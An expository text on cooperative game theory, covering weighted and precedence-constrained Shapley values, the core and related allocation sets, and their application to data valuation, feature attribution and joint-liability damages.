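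The repaired rule isn't additive either. The glove game and u_123 add up to u_12 + u_13. With a weight of 10, player 2 gets 0.861 in the glove game and 0.833 in u_123, but only 0.909 in their sum. Haeringer's axioms therefore require additivity only when every coalition's dividends in the two games have the same sign. Another axiom, "power inversion", requires that if two members of T split u_T in some ratio, they split −u_T in the inverse ratio.

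However, one of his axioms is too strong, because it requires symmetric players' payoffs to be proportional to their weights in every positive game. In u_13 + u_23 with weights (1, 2, 1), players 1 and 2 are symmetric, but his rule gives them 1/2 and 2/3, which are not in the ratio 1 to 2. Partners' payoffs are proportional to their weights in positive games, and the uniqueness proof uses the axiom only for partners, so restricting the axiom to partners repairs the theorem.

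### Finding the weights by comparing positions

Shapley's thesis took the weights as given, and Kalai and Samet's axioms imply only that they exist. Ertemel asks how to find them and adapts Roth's framework, in which one person compares positions in games. Ertemel lets a place in u_T be worth any chance q_i(T) of earning the dollar alone, rather than 1/|T|, provided that the chances of the members of T are non-negative and add up to one. The person remains neutral to ordinary risk and regards a null player's position as worthless.

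Weighted Shapley values follow from Luce conditioning. Let T be part of a larger coalition S, and suppose that the members of T have a positive total chance in u_S. Then each member's chance in u_T must be his chance in u_S divided by that total. If the chances in u_123 are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, those in u_12 must be 3/5 and 2/5. If the chances in u_123 are instead 0, 0 and 1, the condition does not restrict how players 1 and 2 divide u_12, because player 3 has priority over both of them.

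Ertemel proves that, given the other assumptions, the person's valuations form a weighted Shapley value if and only if they satisfy Luce conditioning. Under the same assumptions, Luce conditioning is equivalent to partnership consistency. Billot and Thisse had already linked proportional sharing to Luce's theory of choice, and Ertemel claims no new result about that link. Ertemel's contribution is to state the condition in terms of comparisons a person could make.

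Comparing players two at a time is enough to find their priorities and relative weights. If position 1 in u_12 is worth the whole dollar, player 1 has priority over player 2. If both positions are worth something, the players are in the same class, and the ratio of the positions' values is the ratio of the players' weights. With ten players, 45 comparisons determine the value in every game, and the 968 unanimity games on coalitions of three or more players can be used to test the result.

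For example, suppose the person splits u_12 into 2/3 and 1/3 and u_34 into 3/4 and 1/4, but gives players 1 and 2 the whole dollar in any pair with player 3 or 4. Players 1 and 2 then form the higher class. Ertemel applies these judgments to the game

v = 4u_12 + 8u_34 − 2u_123 + 3u_14.

Player 1 gets 8/3 from the first term, −4/3 from the third and the full 3 from the last. The payoffs are (13/3, 2/3, 6, 2), which add up to v(N) = 13. Player 3 bears none of the loss of the coalition {1, 2, 3}, because priority applies to losses as well as gains.

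Pairwise judgments fit some weighted value only if priority is transitive and the ratios multiply. If position 1 is worth twice position 2, and position 2 twice position 3, then position 1 must be worth four times position 3. Ertemel proves that these two requirements are also sufficient. But a person's judgments about larger coalitions may still disagree with the resulting value. Someone could split u_T equally for every coalition T of up to three players and still split the four-player game into 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, which violates Luce conditioning.

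These results concern exact indifferences, but real answers contain errors. Errors matter most in telling a chance of zero from a very small one, because only zero puts two players in different priority classes. Answers about unanimity games also can't show whether someone is neutral to ordinary risk, which the method must assume to derive values for all other games. Under that assumption, someone who values player 2's position at 10/11 of a dollar in u_12 and 10/12 in u_123 must value it at 0.076 in the glove game. If that seems absurd, the person isn't neutral to ordinary risk or has misjudged one of the unanimity games.

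### Players who must wait for others

Weights make some orders less likely, and priority classes rule some orders out. But classes can't express every restriction on orders. Suppose player 2 can't start until player 1 has finished, while player 3 can come at any time. If player 1 is in a lower class than player 2, then player 3 must be in a class below player 2, above player 1, or both, so he can no longer come at any time.

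Faigle and Kern (1992), in *The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints*, allow any set of such restrictions without cycles. A coalition can form only if it includes everyone its members must follow, and the value is the equally weighted average of the marginal vectors of the permitted orders. In the example, these orders are (1, 2, 3), (1, 3, 2) and (3, 1, 2). Player 2 comes last in two of them and player 3 in one, so u_N splits as (0, 2/3, 1/3). In the glove game, each player gets 1/3 because a different player completes the pair in each order.

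Precedence constraints can rule out most coalitions. In *Values of Games for Information Decomposition*, the players are the 16 subsets of four input variables, and each must come after its own proper subsets. Only 168 of the 65,536 coalitions can form, including the empty one, but at least 1.5 million orders are permitted. Faigle and Kern showed that computing the value exactly under precedence constraints is #P-hard, even when every coalition is worth 0 or 1.

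Needing a player to come first is different from needing his permission. Suppose players 2 and 3 could earn a dollar together, but player 2 can't act without player 1, either because player 1 must come first or because player 2 needs his permission. Either way, the dollar requires all three players, so the game is u_123. The permission value of Gilles, Owen and van den Brink applies the ordinary Shapley value to this game, so player 1 gets a third of the dollar. Under Faigle and Kern's value he gets nothing, because he must arrive before player 2 and so is never last.

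Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2022), in *A characterization of the family of Weighted priority values*, start from the dividends instead of the orders. Player 2, who must wait for player 1, has priority over him. The priority value splits each coalition's dividend equally among the members over whom no other member has priority. In u_N these are players 2 and 3, so the split is (0, 1/2, 1/2). A weighted priority value splits the dividend among these members in proportion to weights. If the players form classes, the weighted priority value is a weighted Shapley value in Kalai and Samet's sense.

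Béal and colleagues explain the difference by saying that precedence restricts which coalitions form in Faigle and Kern's model and only how payoffs are divided in their own. The two values are closer than this suggests, because the priority value also ignores the worths of the coalitions that Faigle and Kern exclude. If a coalition contains player 2 but not player 1, the effects of its worth on the dividends cancel out, because adding player 1 to any coalition with player 2 doesn't change who has priority there. The two values differ only in how the players with priority share.

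One axiom for the weighted priority values requires that when a player leaves, the payoffs of those over whom he has priority do not change. In the glove game, where player 2 has priority over player 1, the priority value pays (1/2, 1/2, 0), and player 1 would still get 1/2 if player 2 left. Faigle and Kern's value pays player 1 1/3 when player 2 is present and 1/2 when he is not. Their value requires player 2 to come after player 1, so player 1 comes before player 3 in two of the three permitted orders, although neither has priority over the other.

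Another axiom requires that moving a null player within the hierarchy not change anyone else's payoff. Faigle and Kern's value violates this too. In u_13, where player 2 is null, it gives player 1 only 1/3, but would give him 1/2 if player 2 didn't have to follow him. The characterisation also uses efficiency and a weak form of differential marginality. If the game changes but two players with the same superiors keep the same marginal contributions to coalitions containing neither of them, their payoffs must move in the same direction. The characterisation doesn't assume additivity.

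The priority value has a defect of its own. Suppose there are four players, player 2 must follow players 1 and 4, and player 3 is free. A coalition is worth 1 if it includes players 1 and 4 and at least one of the others, so

v = u_124 + u_134 − u_1234.

Player 3 gets a third of the dividend of {1, 3, 4} but bears half of the full group's loss, which he splits only with player 2. His payoff is −1/6, although he never lowers any coalition's worth. His share rises when player 2 joins, so the priority value fails the test for random-order values. Faigle and Kern's value gives each of the four players 1/4. One must therefore accept either that unrelated players can affect each other's payoffs through the order of the players, or that a player who never lowers any coalition's worth may get a negative payoff.

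### Combining weights and precedence

*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines general precedence constraints with individual weights. The players are often data points or the inputs of a machine-learning model. The constraints can keep someone who copied a data set from counting as having arrived before its owner, and the weights can reflect a user's lower trust in some sources.

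For a permitted order, let S_t be the first t players, and let M_t be the members of S_t whom no other member of S_t must follow. These are the players who could have come last among the first t. The probability of the order is proportional to

Π w_(i_t) · |M_t|/w(M_t), multiplied over t from 1 to n.

With priority classes, this distribution is Kalai and Samet's. With equal weights, every factor is 1, so all permitted orders are equally likely, as in Faigle and Kern's value. This requires the factor |M_t|. Without it, building the order backwards in the example would put player 3 last with probability 1/2, although he comes last in only one of the three permitted orders.

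The table compares the order distributions in the example, with weights of (1, 1, 2) for the new value:

| | Faigle and Kern | Priority value | Priority-Aware Shapley Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Order 1, 3, 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Order 3, 1, 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Payoffs in u_N | (0, 2/3, 1/3) | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | (0, 1/2, 1/2) |
| Payoffs in the glove game | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) |

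Owen's problem remains. If player 3 has weight x and the others have weight 1, his payoff in the glove game is 2x/[(1 + x)(2 + x)], which also peaks at x = √2.

Weber's four axioms and "maximal support" single out the random-order values that use only permitted orders. Maximal support requires that, in the unanimity game of a coalition that can form, any member who must come before another member gets zero. Three further axioms lead to the formula above. The probability of an order must be a product of factors, one for each position, part of each factor must be proportional to the candidates' weights, and equal weights must make all permitted orders equally likely.

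These last three conditions concern the order distribution rather than the payoffs, so they are less persuasive as principles of fair division. With four or more players, different distributions can give the same payoffs in every game. The condition on equal weights also assumes Faigle and Kern's answer. The chances of coming last are not proportional to the weights either, since with equal weights player 2 comes last twice as often as player 3.

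Drawing orders directly is difficult because their probabilities are known only up to a constant that depends on all the permitted orders. Lee and colleagues use a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which starts from any permitted order and repeatedly picks two adjacent players, in positions k and k + 1. If neither has to follow the other, it swaps them with a probability equal to the average weight in M_k before the swap divided by the average after it, or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. In the example, it always accepts a swap from 1, 3, 2 to 1, 2, 3, since the averages are 3/2 and 1, and accepts a swap from 1, 3, 2 to 3, 1, 2 half the time.

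In tests on four families of artificial constraints, the number of steps before the sampler's starting point stopped affecting its results grew roughly with n², and unequal weights made little difference. On a game with a known answer, a few hundred sampled orders gave a small relative error, and the method remained practical with 8,192 players. The sampler doesn't use any worths during these initial steps, so when each worth requires training a model, most of the computation goes into the marginal contributions.

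The data-valuation experiment had 800 players, each a training image, with 100 from each of eight providers. One provider owned the original images, and another altered them, for example by rotating or blurring them. Four used generative models trained on the first two providers' images. Of the remaining two, one copied images, and the other, a "poisoner", copied images and gave some of them wrong labels at random. The worth of a set of images was the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on them, and the constraints put each image after those it derived from.

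On handwritten digits, both the ordinary Shapley value and a weighted value with only two classes, original and derived images, gave the copier substantial credit. Averaging over the permitted orders preserved more credit for the original sources and could make the copier's value negative. Lee and colleagues then further reduced the credit of the altered images, the copier and the poisoner by increasing their weights.

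A large weight serves as a penalty here, whereas Shapley interpreted it as bargaining ability. It lowers an image's credit because a heavily weighted image tends to arrive late, when more images are already present and it usually adds less. In a game with increasing returns, the same weight would be a reward. The experiment shows that the constraints and weights move credit in the intended direction, but it can't establish how much credit a copier deserves, since there is no correct answer to compare with.

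The feature-attribution experiment divided a neural network's performance among the 12 personal characteristics it used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One set of constraints required only that four demographic characteristics come before the other eight. A second set added relations suggested by an AI model, such as education before occupation. With equal weights, the credits differed noticeably between the two sets. Lee and colleagues also varied each characteristic's weight from 1/256 to 256 while holding the others at 1. Arriving later reduced the credit for age, sex and race and increased it for native country, relationship and occupation. The credit for marital status and capital loss hardly changed.

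Removing or adding a single constraint usually changed the list of credits by less than 5%, measured by its length as a vector, although a few constraints mattered much more. Knowing which ones matter helps a user decide which assumptions to check, but a constraint can be influential even if it is based on a mistaken view of cause and effect.

Both experiments require precedence constraints without cycles. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement by making violations unlikely instead of impossible. With equal player weights, an order has a probability proportional to exp(−βV), where V is the total strength of the priorities it violates and β sets the penalty. If player 1 should precede 2, 2 should precede 3 and 3 should precede 1, all with equal strength, every order violates at least one priority. As β grows, the probability concentrates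 on the three orders that violate only one, (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2), and the payoffs in the glove game approach (2/3, 1/3, 0).

Such circles occur when people compare language models in pairs and prefer one to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. For an ensemble of models with preference data from the website Chatbot Arena, the method's credits varied substantially with β and the player weights. The credits are the final product, so there is no later task to test the settings on, and the paper recommends reporting the credits over a range of settings.

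## The core compared with the sets of random-order and dividend allocations

A rule can pay every player for what he adds and still leave some group better off on its own. In the glove game, the Shapley value gives players 1 and 2 a total of 5/6 of a dollar, but they can earn a whole dollar without player 3. In their lecture slides *The Core*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham ask whether players would willingly form the full group if they knew how it would divide its earnings.

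### The core

The core is the set of payoff lists x that add up to v(N) and satisfy

Σ x_i ≥ v(S), summed over the members i of S, for every coalition S.

A coalition that gets less than its worth could leave and give each of its members more. In the glove game, the conditions for the pairs are x_1 + x_2 ≥ 1, x_1 + x_3 ≥ 1 and x_2 + x_3 ≥ 0. Adding them gives 2(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) ≥ 2. Since the payoffs add up to 1, all three conditions must hold with equality, and the only solution is (1, 0, 0).

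The same addition can show that a core is empty. Each of three players belongs to two pairs, so no core allocation exists if the worths of the pairs add up to more than 2v(N). In the majority game they add up to 3, while 2v(N) is 2. Dehez notes that for superadditive three-player games this is the only way the core can be empty. Olga Bondareva and Shapley independently found the general test in the 1960s. It uses non-negative weights on the coalitions, chosen so that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. The core is non-empty exactly when no such weights make the weighted sum of the worths exceed v(N).

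Dehez and Pacini (2024), in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core*, worked out when the Shapley value is in the core of a superadditive three-player game. Take a game in which single players are worth 0, the full group is worth 1 and the pairs are worth a ≤ b ≤ c. The value is in the core if and only if

c ≤ 1 − (a + b)/4.

If the strongest pair has no objection, the other two pairs have none either. The glove game fails the test because c is 1, which exceeds the right-hand side of 3/4. When all values of a, b and c are equally likely, 64% of the superadditive games with a non-empty core pass the test, but only 30% are convex.

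A small change to the glove game puts its Shapley value in the core. Suppose a buyer pays e dollars for the odd right glove if it comes with a pair, so the three traders together earn 1 + e. Player 2's Shapley value is then 1/6 + e/3. In the core he gets at most e, since players 1 and 3 can earn a dollar without him. The Shapley value is therefore in the core when e is at least 25 cents, and at exactly 25 cents it is (3/4, 1/4, 1/4).

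### Stability or credit

The case for the core is that players act on better offers. If an arbitrator awards (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), player 1 can offer player 2 a quarter of the dollar and keep three-quarters, which is better for both. Player 3 would then have nothing and would sell his glove for a tenth. The bidding can stop only when the price of a right glove is zero, which gives the core division.

This argument is strongest when the players can actually leave. Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026), in *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools*, study insurers, governments and other institutions that pool large risks and can work out what a smaller pool would offer them. They prove that every group of members has a non-empty core if each member's measure of risk is convex, meaning that the measured risk of a weighted average of two risks is never greater than the same weighted average of their measured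 risks.

Another requirement is that existing members never lose when a newcomer joins. The Shapley value, recalculated for each group, does not generally meet it. In the glove game, player 2's share falls from 1/2 to 1/6 when player 3 arrives. If the division must be in the core of every group and no arrival may hurt anyone, player 1 must get the whole dollar even when he has only one possible partner.

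The case for the Shapley value starts from the core's payoff of zero to players 2 and 3, who own the right gloves. Player 1's glove is worthless without one of theirs. If both refused to trade, player 1 would get nothing, and they would lose nothing, since the core already gives them nothing. But the core's condition for these two players requires only that together they get at least v(23) = 0.

The core can also change abruptly. In a market with 1,000 left gloves and 1,001 right ones, each with a different owner, the traders can earn the full 1,000 dollars without any one owner of a right glove. In the core, each owner of a right glove therefore gets nothing and each owner of a left glove gets a dollar. If two owners of right gloves leave, the remaining ones get a dollar each and the owners of left gloves get nothing. In the original market the Shapley value is about 0.51 for a left glove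 and 0.49 for a right one, and it barely changes when the two owners leave.

A stable allocation can also treat equal players unequally. In u_12, giving player 1 the whole dollar is in the core, although player 2 is just as necessary. In *The Fairest Core in Cooperative Games with Transferable Utilities*, Nguyen objects that the Shapley value may be unstable and that a core division may be unfair, and proposes a "fairest core" intended to be both stable and fair.

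In some disputes the parties cannot leave. For example, firms that ran a cartel owe their customers compensation however a court divides it among the firms. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) argues from the axioms of Shapley and Young that the Shapley value is the unique best way to divide such obligations. Breakaway groups then serve only to measure each firm's contribution, and the bidding argument does not apply.

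The Shapley value and the core disagree less in large markets with a clear surplus on one side. With 1,000 left gloves and 1,100 right ones, the Shapley value is about 0.93 for a left glove and 0.07 for a right one, much closer to the core's 1 and 0. In the fourth part of *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, Aumann and Shapley proved that the value is the only outcome in the core for certain games where each player is negligible. These games must be superadditive, and their worths must grow in proportion when every type of player is multiplied by the same factor. The choice between the two solutions therefore matters most to traders in small or nearly balanced markets.

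### Three larger sets

The core is a set of allocations, so the natural comparison is with all the allocations that a family of values can produce in the same game. The Weber set contains the payoffs of all random-order values, which are the weighted averages of the game's marginal vectors. The set of weighted Shapley allocations contains the payoffs for all choices of player weights and priority classes. The dividend set, also called the selectope or Harsanyi set, contains the payoffs of all sharing systems.

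In the glove game, the marginal vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The Weber set consists of all their weighted averages, so it contains every division of the dollar in which no player's payoff is negative.

The weighted Shapley allocations fill the same triangle. Weights of (2, 1, 1) give (5/6, 1/12, 1/12), and weights of (1, 2, 2) give (7/15, 4/15, 4/15). Solving the payoff formulas for the weights shows that every division that gives all three players something comes from exactly one set of relative weights. The divisions that give some player nothing come from priority classes.

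Dividend sharing allows more allocations. For example, player 1 can take both pairs' dividends while player 2 bears the full group's dividend of −1, which gives (2, −1, 0). Players 2 and 3 can each get anything from −1 to 1, as long as player 1 gets no more than 2. These allocations form a pentagon with corners (2, −1, 0), (2, 0, −1), (1, 1, −1), (−1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1), which has seven times the area of the triangle.

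### The chain of inclusions

In every game the four sets are nested:

core ⊆ weighted Shapley allocations ⊆ Weber set ⊆ dividend set.

*Axiomatization of the core of positive games* (Dehez, 2024) states the chain and lists who proved each part. Monderer, Samet and Shapley proved the first step, that the core lies in the set of weighted Shapley values, in 1992. The other two steps hold because every weighted Shapley value is a random-order value and every random-order value comes from a sharing system. Dehez credits the last step to Vasil'ev and van der Laan (2002), but Derks, Haller and Peters had already shown it in *The selectope for cooperative games* (2000). Two consequences of the chain were known before 1992. Hammer, Peled and Sorensen, and independently Vasil'ev, showed in the 1970s that the core lies in the dividend set, and Weber showed in 1988 that it lies in the Weber set.

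Weber's inclusion has a short proof. Derks (1992), in *A short proof of the inclusion of the core*, replaced the usual induction on the number of players with a standard result from convex analysis, and the separation theorem is enough. Suppose that a core allocation x lies outside the Weber set. By the separation theorem, there are numbers y_1, …, y_n such that

Σ y_i x_i < Σ y_i m_i for every marginal vector m.

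Number the players so that y_1 ≥ y_2 ≥ … ≥ y_n, and let them arrive in that order. If S_k is the set of the first k players, the marginal vector m of this order satisfies

Σ y_i m_i = y_n · v(N) + Σ (y_k − y_(k+1)) · v(S_k), summed over k from 1 to n − 1.

The same equation holds for x, with the total payoff of S_k under x in place of v(S_k). Since x is in the core, that total is at least v(S_k), and the differences y_k − y_(k+1) are all nonnegative. So Σ y_i x_i is at least Σ y_i m_i, which contradicts the choice of the numbers y_i.

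For example, suppose any two of three partners can earn 4 and all three can earn 6. The only core allocation is (2, 2, 2), and its weighted sum with weights y = (3, 2, 1) is 12. The order 1, 2, 3 gives the allocation (0, 4, 2), and its weighted sum is 10.

This game also shows that the second step of the chain can be strict. A partner adds nothing if he arrives first, 4 if second and 2 if third. The orders 2, 1, 3 and 3, 1, 2, with probability 1/2 each, give (4, 1, 1). To get 4, partner 1 must always arrive second. Weights can ensure this only if one of the others always comes before him and the other always after him. That leaves a single order, which gives (4, 0, 2) or (4, 2, 0). The weighted allocations therefore include both of these divisions but not their average, (4, 1, 1), so their set is not convex.

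Dehez quotes Monderer, Samet and Shapley as calling their inclusion "somewhat surprising in light of the difference in concept behind these solutions". The definition of the core contains no arrival orders or weights, yet some choice of weights or priorities produces each core division. This does not settle the dispute over the glove game, since weights there can produce every non-negative division, stable or not. It does show that the core division amounts, in Shapley's terms, to absolute priority for player 1.

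### When the sets coincide

In a convex game, where a player's contribution never falls as the coalition he joins grows, the first three sets are the same. For any marginal vector and any coalition S, each member of S joined a coalition that contained all the members of S who came before him, and perhaps others. By convexity, he added at least as much as he would have added to those earlier members alone. Those lower bounds add up to v(S), so S gets at least its worth. Every marginal vector is thus in the core, and so are all their averages. Weber's inclusion gives the converse, so the core is exactly the set of averages of the marginal vectors.

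Shapley described the regular structure of these cores in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (1965) and published an article on the subject in 1971. He showed that each corner of the core is a marginal vector, and that the value is the centre of gravity of the corners when each is weighted by the number of orders that lead to it.

Tatsuro Ichiishi proved the converse in 1981: if every marginal vector is in the core, the game is convex. Let the members of a coalition A arrive first, then player j, then player i. Since the marginal vector is in the core, the coalition A ∪ i gets at least its worth:

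v(A) + [v(A ∪ {i, j}) − v(A ∪ j)] ≥ v(A ∪ i).

Moving v(A) to the right-hand side gives the definition of convexity for one added player, and adding further players one at a time gives the general case. In the glove game, the order 1, 2, 3 gives the allocation (0, 1, 0), so players 1 and 3 get nothing although together they can earn a dollar.

Convexity is sufficient for the Shapley value to be in the core but not necessary, as the example of the three partners shows. A weaker condition, exactness, requires that each coalition receive precisely its worth in some core allocation. Every convex game is exact, but *Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory* (2009) reports Rabie's finding that the Shapley value of an exact game can lie outside the core.

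Even in a convex game, the dividend set can be larger than the core. In the ladder game with three neighbours, for example, no neighbour can get more than 1 in the core, because the other two can save 1 without him. But a sharing system can produce the allocation (2, 1, −1) by giving neighbour 1 the dividends of both his pairs, neighbour 2 the dividend of the third pair, and neighbour 3 the full group's dividend of −1.

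All four sets agree exactly when no coalition of two or more players has a negative dividend. If none does, the dividends of the coalitions inside any coalition S go entirely to members of S and add up to v(S). Any other coalition of two or more players can only add to what the members of S get, so S receives at least its worth under every sharing system. Conversely, if some coalition of two or more players has a negative dividend, a sharing system can make one member bear all of it and give him no share of any positive dividend except that of his one-player coalition. He then gets less than he could earn alone, so the division is outside the core.

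For games with no negative dividends, Dehez turned this agreement into an axiomatic result. Consider rules that assign each such game a set of efficient allocations, pay null players nothing, never pay a player less than he earns alone, and are additive, meaning that the set for a sum of games consists of all sums of allocations from the separate sets. The core is the largest such rule, though not the only one, since the rule that assigns only the Shapley value also satisfies the conditions. In the game c·u_T, with c positive, the conditions allow only non-negative divisions of c among the members of T, and these make up the game's core. Every other game in the class is a sum of such games, so by additivity its core is the sum of their cores.

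### The liability game

Liability cases, such as the earlier one with three drivers, belong to the class in which all the sets agree. Suppose now that the drivers add damages of 2, 4 and 6 in turn, with each accident still depending on the earlier ones. The worth of a coalition is the damage its members would have caused without the others:

v(1) = v(13) = 2, v(12) = 6, v(123) = 12,

v(2) = v(3) = v(23) = 0.

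The game is 2u_1 + 4u_12 + 6u_123. Driver 1 bears the first damage alone, drivers 1 and 2 share the second equally, and all three share the third equally. The Shapley value, which gives each driver's payment, is therefore (2 + 2 + 2, 2 + 2, 2) = (6, 4, 2). Driver 1 pays the most, although his own accident did the least damage, because the two later accidents would not have happened without it.

Payoffs are now amounts owed, so a group objects to paying too much. The core condition for a coalition S requires its members to pay at least the damage they would have caused by themselves. The others therefore pay at most v(N) − v(S), the damage that would not have occurred without them. Driver 3 can refuse to pay more than 6, and drivers 2 and 3 can together refuse to pay more than 10. Dehez and Ferey, who introduced these games, interpret the core in *How to share joint liability* (2013) as the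 set of acceptable judgments, those to which no group of wrongdoers can object.

Within the non-negative divisions of 12, these two limits leave a region with four corners, which are the marginal vectors:

| Order of arrival | Bills (drivers 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | (2, 4, 6) |
| 1, 3, 2 and 3, 1, 2 | (2, 10, 0) |
| 2, 1, 3 | (6, 0, 6) |
| 2, 3, 1 and 3, 2, 1 | (12, 0, 0) |

At the first corner, each driver pays for the damage he added, and at the last, driver 1 pays for everything. Averaging over the six orders gives (6, 4, 2). Averaging the four corners equally gives (5½, 3½, 3), because the second and fourth corners each come from two orders but are counted only once.

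Because the game is convex, each judgment in the interior of the core corresponds to exactly one set of relative weights. Suppose a court makes the drivers pay (5, 5, 2). Driver 3 pays a third of the last damage, so he has a third of the total weight. The other two share the remaining 4 of the last damage and the 4 of the second. Driver 1 pays 3 of this 8, in addition to the first damage of 2, and driver 2 pays 5. The weights are therefore in the ratio 3 : 5 : 4, so the court has in effect judged driver 2 the most at fault. The corner (2, 4, 6) requires priorities, with driver 3 ranked above driver 2 and driver 2 above driver 1.

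Ferey and Dehez (2016) argue in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* that this matches the procedure in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. The procedure divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility. In the model, the dividends show who was causally involved in each part of the damage, and the weights determine how each part is divided according to responsibility.

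A rule that always picks a core allocation may still be unsuitable for a court. The nucleolus makes the largest complaint of any coalition as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. It lies in the core whenever the core is non-empty, and in this case it gives (5½, 3½, 3), the plain average of the corners. Dehez shows that it gives odd results when the last damage is more than twice the second. If the three damages are 2, 4 and 12, driver 3 pays 5⅓ under the nucleolus. If the second damage rises to 5, he pays 5⅔, although the extra damage occurred before his accident and would have occurred without it. His Shapley value is 4 in both cases, a third of the damage he added.
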